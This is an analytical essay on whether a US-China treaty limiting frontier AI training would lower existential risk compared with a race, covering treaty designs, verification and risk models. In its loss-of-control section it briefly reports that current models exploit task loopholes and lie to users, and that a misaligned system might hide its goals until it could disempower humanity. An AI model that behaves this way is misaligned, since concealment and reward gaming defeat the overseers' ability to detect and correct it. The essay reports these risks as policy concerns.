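# Would a US-China Treaty Against Secret AI Training Lower Existential Risk Compared with a Race?

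## What the treaty would forbid and what the race would look like

Under a treaty against secret AI training, the United States and China would limit the capability of the AI systems they train and check each other for hidden programmes. Supporters think this would lower existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The alternative is a race, in which both countries develop the most capable AI they can as fast as they can, with no agreed limit.

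As of December 2026, the US and China have no treaty against secret AI training. They have agreed to discuss AI risks, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. These agreements don't restrict what either country may train. The detailed treaty proposals come from researchers outside government and differ a good deal in what they would forbid.

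### Frontier training and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training program repeatedly adjusts the weights using large amounts of data until the model performs well, and most of the model's abilities come from this stage. Frontier training means training models at least as capable as the best existing ones. Running a finished model for users is a separate activity called inference.

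Both activities need compute: chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Two units recur in the debate. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and researchers give the size of a training run as the total number of FLOP it consumes. An H100e is a unit of compute equal to one H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and it allows analysts to add up chips of different makes and ages in a single figure. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, in the number format common in training. If a run gets 40% of that peak out of each chip, which is an assumption, training takes about this long:

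| Size of the training run | On 1,000 H100e | On 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 29 days |

Controls on AI usually target large training runs because they need so much hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for verification on the thousands of expensive, specialised chips that frontier development takes. Only a few companies can design or make such chips. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026) lists Nvidia and Huawei among the designers and TSMC, Intel and SMIC among the manufacturers, all of them in the United States, in China or in places that depend heavily on one of the two. The biggest data centres are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as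 entire power plants produce. Algorithms, the other main source of progress, leave no comparable physical trace, since a researcher can memorise a new training method and carry it across a border.

Training compute, measured in FLOP, is only a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms and data make models trained with the same amount of compute more capable, so a threshold that excludes dangerous models one year may allow them a few years later. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous model, so they set their limit low.

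### Loss of control, war and the seizure of power

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States are most concerned about losing control of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A model's behaviour emerges from training. Developers do not program its goals line by line, and no one can install a particular goal by adjusting the weights by hand. Current models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent this. A far more capable system with the same faults could permanently disempower humanity, perhaps to stop people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not include human survival.

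Testing may fail to reveal the problem in time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that a sufficiently aware system with the wrong goals might conceal them until it no longer had to. Developers would then be unable to find and fix failures quickly, as most engineering requires.

War between the powers is a separate danger that could occur even if no AI malfunctions. Advanced AI might let one country neutralise another's deterrent, such as its nuclear forces. A government that expects its rival to gain this capability soon has a reason to attack before that happens.

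AI could also allow a small group to seize power permanently. Kokotajlo argued that a president could not plausibly use nuclear weapons to become dictator at home, because they are of little use in domestic politics, whereas superintelligence would be effective at nearly everything, including internal power struggles. Whoever controlled the only superintelligent systems would not need other people's consent or labour.

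Scher and colleagues rank loss of control above the other dangers because they think humanity could probably survive the others. That reasoning works better for war than for tyranny, since a permanent dictatorship sustained by AI would leave people alive but still count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition. A treaty limit that both sides keep postpones loss of control for everybody, but it does less to prevent tyranny if a handful of officials command the most capable systems it permits. If one side secretly broke the limit, all of these dangers could get worse together, because a few people would be rushing to train a powerful system without outside scrutiny, and their rival would have strong reasons to attack once it found out.

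### Two designs for a treaty

The MIRI draft is a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop the advance towards superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely, which might take decades, and would leave existing AI applications in use. It has two thresholds:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the Strict Threshold, the agreement prohibits training.
- Between 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and the coalition monitors the run.

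Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The parties could change both figures during negotiations or afterwards. The ban would cover training runs much smaller than those used for the largest systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so the agreement would forbid a new run of either size.

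By the arithmetic above, a thousand H100e could reach the Strict Threshold in a month. A ban on runs of that size would be hard to enforce unless the parties know where the chips are, so much of the draft concerns hardware. The coalition would register existing chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. To find unreported chips, it would use supply-chain records, intelligence work, power monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. The draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A council of the two governments would direct the arrangement. Countries that stay outside would face sanctions and export controls, and a project that defies the ban would be disrupted if necessary. The designers accept that their plan gives up useful AI capabilities and the American technological lead,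 and that inspections might leak sensitive information.

The AI Futures Project published its alternative, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario, with technical supplements, of what the group would like to happen rather than what it expects. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of Plan A's text, the two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then locate all but about 1.5% of existing chips, by the group's own estimate, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. The monitoring technology is unfinished and would take one or two years to prepare. Each country would still regulate its own companies, which would continue to train and sell models.

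Plan A sets a capability ceiling, the highest level of AI that the treaty permits at a given date, and both countries raise it together over time. In the scenario, the ceiling rises quickly in the early 2030s and stops in the middle of the decade at the level of the best human experts. The parties then spend about ten years using these systems, under heavy guard, to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its developers intend. Superintelligence follows around 2040.

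Kokotajlo described four principles behind the plan to Rodriguez and Cox. Developers buy time by avoiding an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement. They publish nearly everything about how they train models but keep conversations with customers private. They spread AI widely so that other firms and countries catch up with the leaders. Finally, the parties keep the arrangement reversible, even destroying data centres built after the deal if it breaks down. The group estimates a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it.

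The two designs differ on what to do with AI that can do AI research by itself. MIRI wants to stop before anyone builds it, while the AI Futures Project wants to build it slowly and use it for alignment research, partly because it doubts that any agreement can last several decades. As examples of agreements that ended, Astral Codex Ten cites the US-Russian nuclear treaties, which expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. Plan A accepts the risk that expert-level AI will get past its safeguards, which the MIRI draft does not, so that the treaty doesn't have to last as long. Neither team can show by experiment that its choice is safer.

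### What secrecy adds to the problem

If one government openly renounces the limit, or trains a model above it in an inspected data centre, the other can immediately restart its own training or impose sanctions, having lost very little time. The treaty then gives way to a race that both governments know about.

A secret advance is any frontier training that a party conceals in breach of the treaty. The compliant side keeps to the limit while its rival gains on it, and cannot respond until it discovers the programme. Much then depends on two lengths of time. The catch-up time is how many months the secret programme needs to reach the paused leader's capability. The response window is how long the other side can still respond after discovering the programme. A breakout is a secret advance that succeeds before the other side responds.

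A government could hide training in two ways. It could run a covert project on chips it never declared to inspectors, and the other side would then have to find the building. It could also misuse declared chips, for instance by passing off a training run as inference for ordinary customers. Inspectors would then know where the chips were but would have to work out what they were doing. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring of declared chips begins by establishing whether they are running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret projects, and they would allow the United States and China to verify compliance independently as well as through the coalition.

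Whether a covert project could catch up also depends on whether the treaty imposes a freeze or a rising ceiling. A freeze stops the leader from advancing, so even a slow covert project may eventually catch up. Under Plan A the audited projects keep advancing, and the AI Futures Project argues that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with them. Plan A's openness partly offsets this advantage, because a covert project could use the published methods and would need to supply only the hardware.

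### The race in December 2026

The United States may lead China by only months in AI models, but the American government claims a much wider lead in chips. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, the next developer elsewhere would need perhaps a couple of years. These estimates are a year old and indicate only orders of magnitude. On chips, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China's own line of AI chips is "probably many years behind". Bessent is an interested party and made the remark in defence of American export policy.

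That policy is part of the race. Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called a second-tier chip, is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence. They have ordered few while China builds its own supply. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to data centres abroad where Chinese firms rent computing power.

Methods spread from the leading developer to the rest, a process called diffusion, so followers do not have to discover everything themselves. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. If so, slowing American development would also slow China's, and the American lead in months is weak evidence of how fast China would advance alone. Kokotajlo now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules.

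AI agents that write software spread rapidly in early 2026, much as the AI Futures Project had forecast a year earlier in its scenario *AI 2027*. The next threshold forecasters are watching for is the full automation of AI research, after which AI could improve AI to a level far above human ability within months or a few years. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that this would happen by the end of 2028. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited median dates between 2028 and 2033 from independent forecasters. These dates are judgements, and the forecasters disagree about how much further present methods will advance AI. Still, the dates imply that a treaty that takes several years to negotiate could arrive after the event it was meant to prevent.

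Neither government describes its policy as a race without limits, but Washington comes closer. President Donald Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump warned in Shenzhen in November that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi Jinping called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent has called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Xi's language is more favourable to an agreement, but calling for human control does not commit China to any limit on training, and China is still building up its chip industry.

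### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. At the Beijing summit in May, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September during a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

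Xi's state visit to Washington later that month gave the talks formal standing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements. They establish a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI", but only because that is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

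Bessent described the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November. The two countries would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and each would be able to alert the other to serious incidents. A week later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel for these alerts or what would happen after one, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. Even a well-run channel would carry only what a government chose to report, so it could help in an accident but would not uncover a secret training programme.

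The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human taking part. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention the military pledge. The Chinese-language version by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), adds that Trump named superintelligence among the fields for closer cooperation, along with farm products and energy.

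Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese accounts include results from a separate November session of the AI dialogue, so if the session took place, its outcome is not public. The military pledge covers the use of AI but not its training. Bessent said the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the pledge, and a government could fully honour it while training the most powerful models it can.

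Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the known agenda for Miami is tariffs.

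## How to compare the expected risk of the two

A treaty that both sides keep and a treaty that one side secretly breaks carry very different dangers, and a fair comparison with a race has to include both. The case for the treaty rests on four premises:

1. A race without limits carries a substantial existential risk.
2. The risk is lower if both countries keep to the treaty.
3. There is a fair chance that both will keep to it.
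4. If one of them cheats, the result is not so much worse than a race that it cancels the benefit of compliance.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, defend the first premise by pointing to war, loss of control and the chance that the country that starts the race will lose it. An argument for the second premise comes from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability, and to use them for safety work, before stronger ones replace them.

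Premises 3 and 4 have to be judged together, because whether a violation is tolerable depends on the combination of how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

### The formula

The expected risk of a policy is the risk of each possible outcome weighted by the probability of that outcome. Let p₀ be the existential risk if both countries comply, p₁ the risk if one of them advances secretly and the other never responds, and p₂ the risk if both race. Let q be the probability that both comply, and assume for now that every violation goes unanswered. The expected risk under the treaty is then

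q·p₀ + (1 − q)·p₁

and the treaty is safer than the race when this is less than p₂.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets the risk at 10% if the treaty is kept, 20% if it is violated and 40% in a race. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, chose these numbers to illustrate a game-theoretic model of a pause between two AI powers and did not estimate them from evidence. With these numbers, the treaty carries less risk than the race whatever the value of q. The treaty's risk is 15% if compliance and violation are equally likely, and it reaches its maximum of 20% if a violation is certain.

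This happens because p₁ is below p₂. Gan's model takes that ordering as given: p₁ may equal p₂ but never exceed it. Critics of a treaty fear the opposite, that a lone secret programme would be worse than an open race. If they are right, the treaty is safer only when

q > (p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ − p₀).

The top of the fraction is the extra risk of a violation compared with a race, and the bottom is its extra risk compared with compliance. Keeping Gan's other two inputs and raising p₁ gives these break-even values:

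| Both comply (p₀) | Unanswered secret advance (p₁) | Both race (p₂) | Treaty is safer if q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 40% | anything |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | above 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 40% | above 62.5% |

A q of 62.5% is harder to reach than it looks, because both countries have to comply. If each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, q would be 64%, just enough. (In that case there is also a 4% chance that both cheat, which would amount to a secret race. The formula has no separate term for it.)

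Even if an unanswered secret advance meant certain catastrophe, the threshold would rise only to 67%. The gap between p₀ and p₂ has a much larger effect. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that a complete pause is fully safe. On those figures, with p₁ at 90%, q would have to exceed 83%. Gan's simulations, which are separate from the game, put the risk at 2.3% for a three-year pause that both sides keep and 80% for a race. With the same p₁, the threshold falls to about 11%, so a treaty would be preferable even if it would probably fail. The safer someone thinks a race is, the more confident of compliance they need to be before preferring a treaty.

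### One secret programme or two open ones

The simplest reason to expect p₁ to be lower than p₂ is that one programme replaces two. Each frontier project is a separate opportunity to lose control of an AI system. If two projects each carried an independent 20% risk, their combined risk would be 36%, which is close to Gan's figure for the race. A lone programme is also under less competitive pressure, because it can spend a few more months on testing without losing the lead to a rival that has halted. But the cheater needs to finish before inspectors find it, which could bring back much of the hurry.

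Many secret programmes would also fail. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project wins at less than 10% in its Plan A scenario, because the project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough. Since p₁ is an average over successful and unsuccessful attempts, a low success rate lowers it sharply. Suppose the risk were 90% if a secret programme succeeded and 10% if it failed, the same as under a treaty that both sides keep. With a success rate of 10%, p₁ would be 18%. However, the estimate of less than 10% comes from the plan's designers, and the success rate could be much higher under a freeze.

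On the other hand, a covert project would have to do its safety work without outside checks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that a pause could backfire by driving research underground or to less scrupulous developers. If the pause exempts national security, research might move into military programmes, with less oversight and perhaps less competent work on alignment. A government willing to break a treaty against existential risk also probably takes that risk less seriously.

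Gan's simulations provide some support for each view. In them, the follower is six months behind the leader, and its safety knowledge grows half as fast. If both race throughout, the risk to the world is 80%. The risk falls to 29% if the leader alone halts for 12 months while continuing its safety research, then resumes. But it rises to 97% if the leader instead slows down whenever its own monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The leader then slows most when its systems are most capable, so the less careful follower catches up at the most dangerous stage. Neither simulation of restraint includes a secret programme, but the 97% result shows that restraint by the more careful country can make the world less safe, a possibility that the ordering in Gan's game excludes.

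The favourable result also depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish somehow removes the danger from the other's programme, for example by intervening to stop it. If both countries complete their programmes instead, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

Surprise could matter most for the seizure of power. Advocates of racing often assume that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such dominance may require a very large lead, which is hard to get in an open race because rivals copy and steal from one another or sabotage the leader. A country that cheats on a treaty has a better chance of building that lead because the other side has stopped. The most worrying case in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper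 on building treaty controls into chips, is a defector that risks catastrophe in a gamble for a decisive advantage. The paper also argues that good verification would make such a lead harder to build and the gamble less attractive.

If we count only loss of control, a p₁ of 90% against a p₂ of 40% looks extreme, because it would make one secret programme, probably with less compute, more than twice as dangerous as two hurried national ones. A p₁ somewhat above p₂ is easier to believe, especially if the cheating country is much more reckless than the other. A high p₁ is easier to defend if we also count permanent tyranny.

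### If the violation is discovered

Some violations will come to light in time for the other country to restart its own training. Let d be the probability of that, and pᵣ the risk of the race that follows. The expected risk under the treaty becomes

q·p₀ + (1 − q)·[d·pᵣ + (1 − d)·p₁].

In the most pessimistic row of the table, p₁ is 90%. If q is 60%, the compliant side answers half of all violations in time, and the resumed race is as dangerous as the original one, at 40%, then a violation carries an average risk of 65%. The treaty's total risk is 6% + 26% = 32%, which is lower than the 40% risk of racing from the start. If the compliant side never answered a violation, the total would be 42%, slightly worse than racing.

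The resumed race may be more dangerous than the one the treaty prevented. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo warned that chips would accumulate while the deal held, so a later race might start with ten or even a hundred times the compute it would otherwise have had. Safety research done in the meantime would reduce the danger. In the example above, the treaty would keep its advantage unless the risk from the resumed race reached 80%, twice that of the original.

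A treaty can also collapse without anyone cheating, for instance after a quarrel over Taiwan, and this too restarts the race. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), a defence of the plan by one of its writers, rates the breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more neglected risk than a covert project. If so, pᵣ may matter more to the comparison than p₁, which receives most of the attention.

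Under Gan's inputs, an unanswered secret advance carries a 20% risk and a resumed race 40%, so a government that responds to a violation by resuming the race doubles the risk to everyone, including itself. The prospect of a response therefore lowers expected risk only to the extent that it deters governments from cheating.

### World risk and national advantage

All of these figures describe risk to the world. A government also cares about who ends up in control, so it may reject a treaty that would make everyone safer, including its own citizens.

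Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence, and they measure the cost of catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely. When the states are close in capability and consider that cost low enough, the only stable outcome is a race, even if both accept that it will probably end in catastrophe, because each fears the rival's victory more. As the perceived cost rises, both prefer a joint pause but may still race because they don't trust each other. If it rises further, each pauses whatever the other does. They keep the physical risk of a race at 15% throughout and vary how the governments value the outcomes, how evenly matched they are, how much the winner gains and how uncertain the technology is.

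A government can also sign a treaty in bad faith to gain a national advantage. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected to its low estimate for covert projects on these grounds, arguing that China might sign and cheat even with little hope of winning, because the treaty would slow American progress anyway. Whether a treaty lowers expected risk is therefore a separate question from whether governments would sign and keep it, although the second helps determine q.

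### Which outcomes count

The calculation also changes with the definition of an existential catastrophe. In Gan's game, a catastrophe is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, which leaves out a government that keeps control of its AI and uses it to rule permanently. That outcome is existential too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that the most common concern among supporters of racing is one form of this outcome, in which an authoritarian state gains lasting dominance over the world, abolishes free elections and entrenches totalitarian control.

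Suppose lasting authoritarian rule adds 5 percentage points of risk if both countries comply, 10 if both race and 45 after an unanswered secret advance, when the winner has no rival close enough to resist. These additions are invented for illustration. They bring the three risks to 15%, 50% and 65%, respectively. The treaty then has a lower expected risk than the race only if q exceeds 30%, whereas with Gan's original inputs it did at every value of q.

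That result holds if dictatorship is as bad as extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that extinction may be substantially worse than domination by an adversary. A regime that looks permanent might also end. If dictatorship counts half as much as extinction, the weighted figures are 12.5%, 42.5% and 45%, and the treaty again has the lower risk at every q. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about the treaty because they disagree about how bad dictatorship is compared with extinction.

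People may also disagree about whose victory would be a catastrophe. An American who fears only Chinese domination will count the risk of a Chinese breakout and ignore that of an American one. A race looks safer to that person, but only if the United States is likely to win, which Rendall and colleagues stress is not guaranteed. A treaty carries some risk of tyranny even when everyone complies. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong apparatus of control and push the future in a totalitarian direction. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres is very unlikely to have that effect, but the risk would be greater if dangerous training no longer required a data centre, because a long treaty could then need to control every powerful computer.

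### What delay costs

While the treaty holds, the world still faces nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might reduce. The formula can include these dangers in p₀. If they carry a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, a ten-year delay raises p₀ from 10% to about 11%. At 1% per year, it raises p₀ to about 19%, still well below the race's 40%. At that higher rate, a delay of about 40 years would eliminate the treaty's advantage. Astral Codex Ten predicts that AI risk will fall with delay while the other risks rise until the two are equal, and supports waiting decades but not centuries.

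Existing AI systems also pose some danger during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that stops training stronger systems but continues its safety research. If the research achieves nothing, a pause of δ months at a monthly danger of w adds δ·w of exposure. If the research reduces the danger at a rate m per month, the pause adds only w·(1 − e^(−mδ))/m, and the knowledge gained also protects every later stage. At a rate of 5% per month, a 12-month pause adds as much exposure as nine months without any learning. The pause is worthwhile if the later protection outweighs the added exposure.

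Premise 2 therefore depends on safety research continuing to advance while capabilities do not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge the argument that safety research might stall, because researchers learn most from studying the most advanced systems and can use those systems as assistants. Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest just after human-level AI becomes available. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to reach that point quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which fits Plan A's late pause better than MIRI's early halt.

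A short model on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, shows how long a delay might be justified. Let b be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and λ the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk of deploying superintelligence. In the model, humanity is most likely to survive if it waits to deploy until that risk has fallen to b/(b + λ). With b at 0.1% and λ at 10%, that threshold is about 1%. If the risk starts at 40%, the wait would last about 37 years.

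A government that thinks mainly of its own survival will stop waiting sooner, because it faces dangers, such as defeat in a nuclear war, that would destroy it without ending humanity. If it estimates the risk from these dangers at 1% per year, it should accept a deployment risk of about 9% and wait only 15 years. On this model, a government might reasonably leave the treaty while the world would still gain from keeping it.

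The formula leaves out ordinary deaths because they are not an existential risk, but a government choosing a policy would have reason to consider them. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could save many of them by curing disease and ageing. He considers only the interests of people now alive, and assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 if they survive its launch. On those assumptions, launching it immediately is better than never launching it unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds 97%.

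A treaty that only delays superintelligence does much better by the same standard. Suppose a race produces superintelligence immediately, with a 40% risk of killing everyone, while a treaty that both sides keep delays it by ten years and lowers the risk to 10%. Using Bostrom's life expectancies and no discounting, people alive today could expect to live about 840 more years with the race and 990 with the treaty, even though more than a fifth of them would die during the wait. The treaty remains better for them as long as the delay is shorter than about 17 years. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations should accept a longer delay, since extinction would prevent those generations from ever living.

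## How much risk a race carries and how much a working treaty removes

Nobody can measure the existential risk of a race, or of a treaty that both countries keep, so researchers model both. The older models use game theory to work out when competitors take less care. Gan's simulations go further by estimating the probability of catastrophe from assumptions about speed, danger and safety research.

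### Why racing might add risk

A country in a race has to divide its chips and researchers between making AI more capable and making it safe. Competition pushes it towards capability, because safety work doesn't stop a rival from finishing first. Faster progress also leaves less time to study each generation of systems.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race also takes away much of the value of existing safety research. Tests for dangerous abilities and audits for hidden goals are useful mainly because a developer can hold back when the results are bad, but a developer that expects a rival to overtake it has a strong reason to carry on anyway.

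Fear that a rival's superintelligence would cancel out a country's nuclear deterrent could also lead to war. Katzke and Futerman (2024) suggest in *The Manhattan Trap* that the threatened country might attack data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. It might hold off if it thought it could still win the race, but that would require the race to stay close. If AI brings only gradual military gains, the motive for such an attack and the case for racing are both weaker.

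Less advanced AI could also destabilize nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that it might help one side find the other's missile submarines, let autonomous weapons disable command systems, or shorten the time leaders have to decide whether an attack is real. A race would leave diplomats less time to deal with these risks. The models below do not include war, so they understate this part of the danger of racing.

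### How rivalry reduces care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the original formal model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

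A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s·e to it. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

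s = µ/(e·n),

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team takes half of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Teams behave differently when they know more. If each knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's care depends on its lead: a leader ahead by Δ sets its safety at Δ/e, the point at which the second team no longer gains by cutting corners to overtake it. With e at 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

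| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If they do know their own, hiding their rival's capability reduces the risk in some cases but not in others. With the rival's capability hidden, the winner takes very large risks only if both teams are weak, whereas with all capabilities public, it is enough for the teams to be close. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With e at 1 and µ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the three probabilities to 60%, 67% and 67%.

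In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model two states, and a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance, k, which is again capability minus safety:

probability that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As m grows, even a tiny lead settles the outcome, so each state has more to gain by neglecting safety, and risk generally rises.

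Learning about a rival's capability can lower or raise the danger. Two states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but sacrifice safety to win if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive. In one worked example with high enmity, it becomes stronger at m = 6, where m measures decisiveness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its long-range missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own and learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Better information might have prevented the rush. But information can also speed up a race. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, publicly showed a small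 Soviet lead and prompted the American government to move faster. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit it.

The race in the model also becomes more dangerous if either side's systems can cause a disaster, not just the winner's. A state that takes precautions then falls behind, while its rival shares the benefit. This version seems closer to a real AI race, since both countries would be running powerful systems long before either finished.

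The United States and China are fairly close in AI models, and a race could be very decisive if AI begins to automate AI research. Under those conditions, better information about a rival raises the danger, and treaty inspections would provide that information. The treaty's limits would stop either side from acting on the information while the treaty held, but if it collapsed, both governments might know exactly how close the race was.

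The models in Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. let competitors choose how careful to be, but not whether to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) allows firms to stop advancing a technology that endangers all of them. When the danger is high relative to the profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If the firms cannot monitor one another perfectly, the result is a war of attrition, in which each keeps going while it waits for the others to give up.

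The risk also depends on how the country that is behind behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they have made it safe. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is less reassuring, since it suggests that being behind encourages unsafe development. This work identifies bitter enmity, a narrow gap and a large reward for a small lead as conditions that would make a race worse, but none of it estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe.

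### Danger month by month

Gan simulates a stretch of AI development called the takeoff period. It begins with AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends with AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. An index of capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The chance of catastrophe in any month, given that none has happened yet, is the hazard:

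hazard = [h(F) + k(F)·(rate of increase in F)] · e^(−S).

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. It builds up every month, because a model that runs longer has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. The term with k(F) covers the danger of moving up to a stronger model, which may behave in ways its developers have never seen. This danger depends on how far capability advances. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers at every later level of capability. A pause therefore stops the danger from advances, while the danger from existing models continues but shrinks as S grows.

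A hazard of 1% per month adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. In Gan's baseline, a leader developing at full speed without a rival has a 75% chance of catastrophe, half of it from holding capable models and half from advancing. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range, which the leader crosses in the last three months.

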